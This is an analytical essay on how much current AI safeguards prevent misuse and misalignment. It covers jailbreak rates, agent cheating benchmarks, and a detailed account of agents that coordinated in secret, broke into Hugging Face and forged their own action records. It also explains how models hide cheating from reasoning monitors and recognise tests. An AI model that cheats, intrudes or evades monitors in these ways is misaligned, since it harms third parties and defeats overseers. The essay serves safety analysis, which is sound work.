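Stopping ordinary harmful requests can require far fewer wrongful refusals. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single requests in seven languages, without its production classifiers. The model avoided giving harmful help 94.7% of the time. Adding the standing instructions from Anthropic's consumer website raised this to 99.5%, which removed about 90% of the harmful answers. Wrongful refusals of sensitive but legitimate requests rose from zero to 0.34%, or about one in 300. The test covered only people who simply ask for harmful help, not determined attackers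 who try other methods.

### Why a blocked request is not a prevented harm

Attackers can try repeatedly, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) estimates that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. A safeguard that blocked 93% of independent attempts would produce roughly that result. By the same calculation, Astra's 91.5% refusal rate would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

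Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, but each failure also gives the developer another chance to notice and suspend the account. OpenAI applies a stricter version of Astra's refusals to accounts it considers high risk. Its system card scores some tests by whether the model withstands every attack in a series, which is a better measure of protection against attackers who keep trying than the share of single requests it refuses.

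Attackers can also switch to a different model. Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to write working attacks on known software flaws. Anthropic reports that the testers never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got a working attack by using a less capable model for the steps that Fable 5.1 would not provide. Anthropic thinks weaker models could probably have done about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1's safeguards worked as intended but would not have prevented these attacks.

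Criminals don't necessarily need a leading chatbot. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Attackers could also use specialised biological AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and more than half of those were fully open source.

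Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for help with a crime and its safeguards block all of them. Fifty give up, 30 find another model that will help, and 20 find what they need in books or on websites. The safeguards blocked every request but prevented at most half of the crimes, and possibly fewer, since some of the 50 who gave up might have failed even with the chatbot's help.

A ceiling assumes that every company adopts safeguards, which would stop some of this switching. The 30 people could no longer turn to a careless company's chatbot, but they could still use an open-weight model with the safeguards removed, or a weaker model that its developer considers harmless. To estimate efficacy, an analyst therefore has to work out what attackers would use instead if every company had safeguards, and red-team tests of a single product don't show that.

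A successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily cause harm. One researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, but SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed this, having found that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information available in public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, so its finding doesn't settle the matter. The UK AI Security Institute similarly notes that its own tests measured whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether the answers were accurate or a novice could use them. In Active Site's trial, language models gave novices no significant help in the laboratory, even though some of the models had no biosecurity safeguards.

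Safeguards prevent less harm than their blocking rates suggest, because people who are blocked can retry or switch to another model. But the answers that get through can be useless, so a safeguard that occasionally fails may still prevent nearly all the harm that depended on the model's help.

### What remains after someone downloads a model?

Researchers can inspect open-weight models, and companies can run them without sending private data to anyone. But a developer who publishes a model's parameters loses control over most of its safeguards.

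Refusal training comes with a downloaded open-weight model, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples can undo it quickly, sometimes with only dozens of them. A developer can supply a classifier alongside the model, and a careful business will probably use it, but someone planning a crime can leave it out. IISD, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace as well as to prevent.

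Even if every open-weight developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests and releases it with a good classifier, these safeguards may therefore achieve little. If a thousand people download one of these models and one of them strips out the safeguards and posts the altered copy online, 99.9% of the copies in circulation may still have their safeguards. But the people who intend harm will choose the altered copy, so the safeguards will be missing from almost all harmful uses.

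Filtering the training data is more promising because it leaves less harmful knowledge in the model for an attacker to extract. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) concludes that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. An attacker then has to work out what is missing, find it and train the model on it, which takes data and computing power. That would probably stop many novices, but not a well-funded group with its own experts.

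Even if no user supplies the missing material, an AI agent that can search the web might find it by itself. The UK AI Security Institute says the evidence for filtering is early and that it is unclear how precise and effective filtering can be in practice. Filtering is better suited to pathogens than to hacking or fraud. A model can be useful to most people without information on how to make a virus more dangerous, but one that can find and repair software flaws already has much of the information an attacker needs.

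Filtering also has to happen before training. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release can filter the data for the next model, but the old model stays in circulation.

### How far behind are open models?

The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed models in late 2025. The four-month figure comes from a collection of standard benchmarks, and the eight-month figure from tests of how long a task a model can complete. The institute suggests the figures may differ because developers of open models concentrate more on the standard benchmarks, or because their models are especially weak at long tasks. If the second explanation is right, open models may be further behind at planning an entire cyberattack than at answering questions about one.

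The gap narrowed over the year and a half to January 2025. After that, whether it narrowed or widened depended on which tests the institute used. It could widen again if training costs rise beyond what open developers can afford, or if the leading ones stop publishing their models' parameters.

Safeguards on closed models are much less effective at preventing misuse if open models gain the same abilities within a few months. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in a closed model today and in an open one eight months later, and that without safeguards the resulting harm would occur evenly over five years. Safeguards on closed models would cover every capable system for only 13% of that period, or 7% if the gap were four months. After that, the closed models would still be safer, but a determined attacker could use the open one.

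This calculation is probably too pessimistic for some kinds of misuse. Many people who would misuse a chatbot on impulse won't learn to run their own model, and the largest open models need expensive hardware. The calculation also assumes that no open developer filters its training data. But it may be about right for careful, well-resourced attackers.

### Two limits that researchers have proved

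Better engineering could improve many of these results, but some goals are provably out of reach. For example, no technique can distinguish the doctor's request from the poisoner's identical one by its text. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues prove a less obvious limit that applies even when harmful and harmless prompts differ.

Ball and colleagues' proof applies to filters that are separate from the model and have no access to its internal workings. It relies on standard assumptions from cryptography, roughly that some hidden messages can't feasibly be recovered without the right key or enough computing time. If a model can recover a message that its filter can't, an attacker can hide a harmful request in a prompt that the filter classifies as harmless. Ball and colleagues also show that filters on a model's answers can face a similar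 barrier. They conclude that developers can't make a model safe just by adding separate filters, because judging a request can require as much intelligence as answering it.

The proof means that no such filter can be guaranteed to catch everything. It doesn't establish how many real attackers would get through, and the bounty results suggest that few people get past the best current systems. The proof doesn't cover the probe that Cunningham and colleagues use, because the probe reads the model's activations, but that doesn't guarantee that the probe is secure. The proof also doesn't apply to checking a user's identity or leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model.

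Watermarks add a hidden statistical pattern to an AI system's output so that others can later recognise a fake photograph or an automated propaganda post. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without noticeably reducing the quality of the output. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge whether an altered version is still good and can make small changes that often preserve its quality. Enough of these changes remove the pattern and leave the output about as good as before.

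Zhang and colleagues removed the watermarks from three text systems and from image systems with only a minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve, because better models are better at rewriting and judging text.

Weaker watermarks are still possible and could identify content from people who don't bother to remove them. They may catch a lot of casual deception but little organised fraud. The proof also doesn't rule out digital signatures, which a news agency or camera maker can attach to genuine pictures to give viewers a reason to trust them without having to detect every fake.

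### Can safeguards succeed by causing delay?

Breakable safeguards can still be useful if they add so much work that novices give up, as in Clymer and colleagues' model. On this view, raising the time testers needed from ten minutes to seven hours is a real achievement, even though they succeeded both times.

How much the extra work deters people depends on what they were planning. Seven hours might put off someone with a passing interest in hacking a former employer, but it adds little to a weapons project that would take months. The time needed can also drop suddenly. The ten-minute attack was quick because somebody had already made the weakness public, and a seven-hour jailbreak could become a ten-minute one as soon as its inventor posts it online. A developer can keep jailbreaking slow by finding and patching new jailbreaks quickly, but only on models it hosts itself.

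The UK AI Security Institute argues more broadly that delaying misuse is useful. It expects that developers won't be able to protect every system with a given dangerous ability, because building such a system gets cheaper every year. But strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know about an ability that most criminals can't yet use, which gives governments and companies time to prepare.

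Developers already try to give defenders a head start. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders, but not to the general public. Defenders can use this time to find and repair flaws before open models can exploit them.

The value of the buffer depends on how defenders use it. In the five-year example, an eight-month delay prevents 13% of the harm even if nobody prepares. If defenders use the delay to halve the harm that follows, the total reduction rises to 57%. Most of that reduction comes from public defences, so a ceiling for model-level techniques alone would exclude that part, even though the defences might not have been ready in time without the safeguards. Eight months also helps more with some harms than others, since a software company can repair many flaws in that time but a country would struggle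 to build new vaccine factories.

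## How well do current techniques prevent errors and unintended behaviour?

Errors and misalignment might be easier to prevent than misuse, because they usually don't involve a person who keeps trying to get past the safeguards. Current techniques do well in tests. A written instruction cut cheating by AI agents by about three quarters, and some training methods and product safeguards cut other bad behaviour by 90% or more. But agents that behave well in one test can behave much worse in slightly different conditions, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents did so on a large scale.

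### What goes wrong in ordinary use?

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents. The complaints are unverified, and a language model sorted them into categories, sometimes placing one complaint in several. The largest named category is overeagerness, at 43%. Destructive actions appear in 17%, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 9%, and reward hacking (cheating on a task in a way that still earns a good score) in 6%. The model rated 41% of the incidents as doing no real damage and 3.4% as severe.

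Researchers have measured cheating more carefully than most of these problems, but it accounts for a small share of user complaints. This may be partly because users have no reason to suspect cheating when the work passes its checks.

Unsafe advice to people in distress is harder to score than a failed task. A reply can be accurate and still be the wrong thing to tell someone who is suicidal, and a test that scores single replies would miss a danger that builds up over months, as in the Character.AI case. Sycophancy tests cover part of the problem, since a chatbot that agrees with everything may also agree with a user's despair, but a low sycophancy score doesn't show how many people a chatbot has harmed.

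False statements are easier to check, and researchers understand their causes better.

### Why do language models make things up?

Developers first train a language model to imitate a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and behave well, which is called post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the first stage leads to false statements even if every document in the training text is true.

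Their proof turns writing into a true-or-false quiz. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number in each. Half of the quiz consists of valid statements from the training distribution and half of errors picked at random. The base model "accepts" a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. If q is the share of the quiz that it gets wrong, then

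rate of false statements ≥ 2q − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small.

The model can fail the quiz by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts can't exceed the probability that it writes one of them. A calibrated model gives the statements it rejects, valid and false together, about as much probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid ones get at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total, so the rest of that probability must be on errors. The share of errors accepted and the share of valid statements rejected therefore add up to at most the model's rate of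 false statements plus the two small terms. The factor of 2 is there because each kind of statement makes up half of the quiz.

Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, and each person's has 364 possible wrong answers. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how much remained unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction for limited data, so for a perfectly calibrated model it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 19% with a billion.

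The proof does not show that false statements are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed set of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make anything up. The theorem would not apply to this program because it would be badly calibrated in their sense. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4. The theorem therefore sets a minimum error rate for base models, but not for the chatbots people use.

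It also covers only errors caused by facts missing from the training text. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, though no fact was missing. DeepSeek-R1, a better model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly found one.

The theory also does not always define falsehood as people normally would. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version of the proof, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything the source documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia left out. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text has no errors. Real training text has many, and a model may repeat them.

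Post-training reduces false statements, but the way researchers grade models encourages guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model knows 80 answers on a 100-question test with four options each. It scores 80 if it answers "I don't know" to the rest and about 85 if it guesses, but guessing also adds about 15 false answers.

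Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t, and that a correct answer earn one point and a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 60% confident would lose three points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Any benchmark could use this rule now, so the obstacle is adoption. But the argument for the rule is theoretical, and an analyst can't use it to estimate how many false statements the rule would prevent.

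### How much can developers reduce cheating by agents?

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested the simplest remedy for cheating, telling the model not to do it. The study gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. They solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly.

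The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a fall of 74%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test. This shift matters for a ceiling weighted by severity, because breaking into the test's infrastructure could harm people outside the test, while looking up an answer does not.

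Other testers have also found that leading models cheat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's hacking tests cheated.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives results for 20 models on 25 ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table also includes results from InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

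| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

If people used these eight models equally, the average cheating rate would be about 19%, and bringing them all down to Astra's rate of 0.8% would remove 96% of the cheating. Most of the cheating on this test therefore comes from a gap in adoption, meaning that at least one company already does much better. Only the 0.8% that would remain is a limit of today's best technique.

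Closing that gap may be harder than installing a filter. Gray Swan compares finished models that differ in size, age and training, so its results don't show what made Astra cheat less. Even one company's models can have very different rates, with Google's three ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. If OpenAI's method depends on training details that nobody else knows, other developers can't adopt it yet.

### Do good test results carry over to real use?

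A model may behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2025 while working with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. The two companies tried to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information, such as by hiding that it broke a rule. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models to read principles against such behaviour and reason about them before acting. In test situations not used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from over 10% to under 1%.

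However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they took fewer covert actions when they wrote this. Recognition of the tests may therefore explain some of the fall.

An invented example illustrates how much this could matter. Before training, a model takes covert actions 12% of the time. After training, it does so 0.2% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate is about 0.7%, a reduction of 94%. If it never mistakes real use for a test, the rate there is 5%, a reduction of only 58%.

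Agents can also behave differently in real work than in tests because they see what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw a cheat get accepted also cheated.

Catching a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Cheating also continued on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

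Vaid's tasks are different from Gray Swan's, so multiplying one set of results by the other would not be valid. But a developer who tests agents one at a time could measure a rate near 2% and then release them into conditions where the rate is closer to 44%.

The number of runs matters as well. At Astra's rate, a million runs would still include 8,000 with cheating.

### When a technique hides the problem

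In October 2026, Google disclosed a training error that made a model look more honest while it cheated more. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of cheating. During a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model.

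With the penalty, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who tracked only the words in the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times at the start and did not mention 112 of those cheats. If actual cheating rose by 26%, it would have cheated 1,260 times at the end and not mentioned 459, about four times as many. The number of cheats it did mention would have fallen by only about 10%, far less than we would expect from the 61% drop in vocabulary.

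Google also looked at a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation* into the Hugging Face attack argues that the danger depends on how a developer trains the reasoning. If training rewards finished tasks and also punishes any mention of cheating, a model does best by cheating without mentioning it. A separate phase that rewards only clear reasoning would not create that incentive. This seems plausible, but developers would need to test it as Google tested its mistake, by checking the model's solutions as well as its written reasoning.

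### What happened at Hugging Face?

The Hugging Face incident is unusually valuable evidence because nobody designed it as a test of alignment. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. An agent passes a task by breaking into a program and retrieving a hidden string, called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account.

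Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a message in the store by creating folders with meaningful names. Other agents found it and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

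Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. They could have submitted these answers and passed. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer that didn't exist. They tried to swap the programs they had to attack for easier ones, and to alter the records of their own actions. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks.

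The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent found login credentials exposed on the internet on 10 July, and by the next afternoon another was running commands on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board, more than 90% joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

A few agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated over unauthorised access until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the post as permission. Vaid similarly found that exposure to other agents' cheating is often enough to make an agent cheat.

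The agents also learned to make their records display one command while they ran another. METR found at least 96 transcripts with such false outputs, about 7% of those it examined, though all were small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A person relying on the same records could still have been misled.

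### Would existing safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI ran these tests without the standing instructions, restrictions and automatic reviewers that its products use. It later found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also believes its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

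On this account, the incident happened largely because available techniques had not been adopted, so an upper estimate of what they could prevent should include much of the harm. Some caution is needed, though, because OpenAI improved its monitor using what it had learned from the incident, which makes detecting that same incident an easy test. The hundredfold reduction also comes from an evaluation that OpenAI built afterwards and, as with any other test, it is uncertain how well the result would hold in real use.

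An alert prevents harm only if somebody understands it and acts. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. Their staff closed one route that the agents had used and rebuilt the software store, which erased the messages, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

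Some of the causes lay in training, so product safeguards would not have removed them. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded cheating by probing computer systems, and that this cheating became more common during the run. Unauthorised communication also increased, probably because OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams. The company is now training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

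The independent investigation was limited. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI, could study only events up to 13 July and had no access to the main model involved. The investigation did not cover the agents' later actions, which included gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters by 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions other than what the report notes.

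The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

### Will present techniques work on more capable systems?

A ceiling on projected harm has to cover systems that don't exist yet. Researchers disagree about how far today's results apply to them.

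The optimistic view is that developers can find each fault, fix it and check the result, as engineers do in other industries. Some of the newest and most capable models misbehave least. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in under 1% of Gray Swan's runs, and Google's rate fell from 62.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% with Gemini 4 Neon. If capability alone caused cheating, we would expect more capable models to cheat more. The Hugging Face attack also had causes that engineers can address, including impossible tasks, a shared software store, rewards for cheating and missing monitors. The agents wrote down what they were doing in language that people could mostly follow.

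OpenAI is less confident than that, calling the incident a "warning shot" and accepting that it may have to slow the development of new capabilities until its safeguards catch up. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* argues that the company still treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

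Pessimists can point out that cheating has become more sophisticated even where it has become rarer. OpenAI has seen models move from simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a website, to exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Cheating at a rate of 0.8% could do more damage than cheating at a rate of 60% if each incident is serious enough. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, which would make their improving scores weaker evidence than they seem.

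Oversight could also become harder. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate roughly 1,300 transcripts from a single week, or about $300 each. It had to rely on AI systems to read most of them, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. In a footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion, METR describes an AI reader that failed to say explicitly that an agent's action was malicious. One commenter worries that in future no single transcript will reveal that agents are coordinating.

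Much of the disagreement is about whether models' reasoning will stay readable. Monitoring and after-the-fact investigations both depend on it, so losing it would weaken several techniques at once. One commenter thinks the prediction that monitoring will stop being sensible within a year is too strong, since the reasoning is still fairly clear and developers could train models to keep it that way. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider readability before building a system that performs better but reasons less transparently. A developer who waits for the final tests may find nothing wrong because the evidence is no longer visible.

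*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, suggests that the attack might be the last major warning. If so, developers couldn't count on fixing each fault after it appears, which the optimistic case depends on. But there have been many smaller incidents so far, and companies changed their methods after at least some of them.

The optimists have better evidence about present systems, because they can cite measured reductions. Those measurements are much weaker evidence about systems that can recognise most tests or hide their reasoning, so an analyst could reasonably use a separate efficacy figure for each kind of system. Suppose systems like today's cause 30% of the projected harm from misalignment, and much more capable systems cause the other 70%. If safeguards prevent 95% of the harm within reach from the first group and 50% from the second, overall efficacy would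 be about 64%. If they prevent only 10% from the second group, it would be about 36%, with the same test results on today's models.

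## What do several imperfect safeguards achieve together?

No safety technique works every time, so developers combine several. A company might train its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations with a classifier and monitor accounts, so that a would-be weapon maker has to get past all three. Engineers call this defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is like a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The International AI Safety Report (2025) recommends the approach for general-purpose AI but says it is unlikely to be enough on its own.

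### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, one attack in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three.

Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three at once. This is a common-cause failure. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975. For n equally reliable safeguards, a simple version is

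joint failure rate ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

Here p is the share of attacks that each safeguard misses, and β (beta) is the share of those misses that come from the common cause. The first term is the chance that the common cause defeats every safeguard, and the second is the chance that they all fail separately. With p = 0.1, β = 0.1 and three safeguards, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. That is more than ten times the chance if the safeguards were independent.

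All three safeguards fail together 1.07% of the time, almost entirely because of a weakness they share. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness lowers that rate only to 1.01%, whereas halving β, the share of each safeguard's failures caused by the common weakness, lowers it to 0.59%.

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes several components to that cause. For instance, two valves might have the same software or maintenance staff. AI safeguards can also have coupling factors. When OpenAI ran its hacking benchmark without its product safeguards, one decision removed the standing instructions, the restrictions and the automatic reviewers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model likewise escapes the developer's identity checks and account monitoring in one step.

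### Tests of safeguards in combination

An AI agent with access to a company's computers can delete a database with one command, so some companies check each action before it runs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested two such checks. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in a command's text, and the other was a language model that judges the command. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

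| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Together, the two AI judges missed almost five times as many dangerous actions as would be expected if their errors were independent. Fitting the beta-factor formula to their results gives a β of about 46%. For comparison, Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values between 1% and 10% for industrial sensors. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

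Together, the fixed rules and the AI judge did about as well as independent checks would. Yang does not conclude that they are independent, because the sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation. No attacker tried to evade the checks in the study.

The judges probably missed some of the same dangerous actions because those actions are hard for any language model to recognise as dangerous. Yang could not establish how many of the shared misses this explains. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

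A safeguard's individual score was also a poor guide to what it added to the others. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule set's own misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that the original rules and a panel of three AI judges would together have missed. A safeguard can also differ from the others without being useful. On a separate collection of actions, mostly from areas the standard rules didn't cover, those rules missed 53% of the dangerous ones.

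Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern in Anthropic's classifiers. Combining a classifier with a probe, which reads the model's internal activations, stopped substantially more attacks than either alone. Combining two classifiers helped only modestly, and their scores were more closely correlated than those of the classifier and the probe.

Programmers encountered this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same with AI-written programs. A majority vote among five of these programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

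### Which alignment techniques might fail together?

Alignment techniques, which are meant to give AI systems acceptable aims, are harder to test in combination because the failures that matter most may occur only in future systems. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, therefore reasoned through how seven techniques would fare under seven conditions that could make them fail:

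- *Cost*: safety makes a system so expensive or so much less capable that developers won't pay the price.
- *Capability*: AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- *Deception*: models learn early in development to pretend to be aligned.
- *Collusion*: AI systems cooperate to undermine oversight.
- *Emergent misalignment*: narrow training, such as on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
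- *Checking*: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- *Generalisation*: good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system rates answers using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
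| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, plus collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, and training builds the combined skill into a new system | Cost, generalisation |
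| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |

The first three techniques overlap most, with five conditions in common. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have exactly the same conditions. Dung and Mai say the overlap arises because the techniques rely on the same standard training process and on the assumption that judging work is easier than doing it.

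Debate and representation engineering make a more promising pair, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification also avoid most of the conditions, but at a high cost.

Dung and Mai analysed the techniques conceptually and did not measure how often they fail. A technique with two failure conditions in their table could fail more often than one with six if its two are more likely to occur. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may also fail on different occasions. Some of the judgements are close calls, and the paper's table and text do not always match. In the text, Dung and Mai warn that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as vulnerable to neither. They also count extreme capability as a failure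 mode for Scientist AI in the text but mark it as unclear in the table.

Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory, but it suggests a problem for a ceiling based on existing techniques, because the techniques that fail differently are mostly not ready for use. They know of no leading system trained with iterated amplification and no demonstration of debate in one, and Scientist AI would need new training methods. The remaining four, which are the first three techniques and representation engineering, are all vulnerable to deception and dangerous generalisation. Monitoring and access limits might still catch some of the resulting failures, but Dung and Mai left such measures out.

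### Why an intelligent adversary is different

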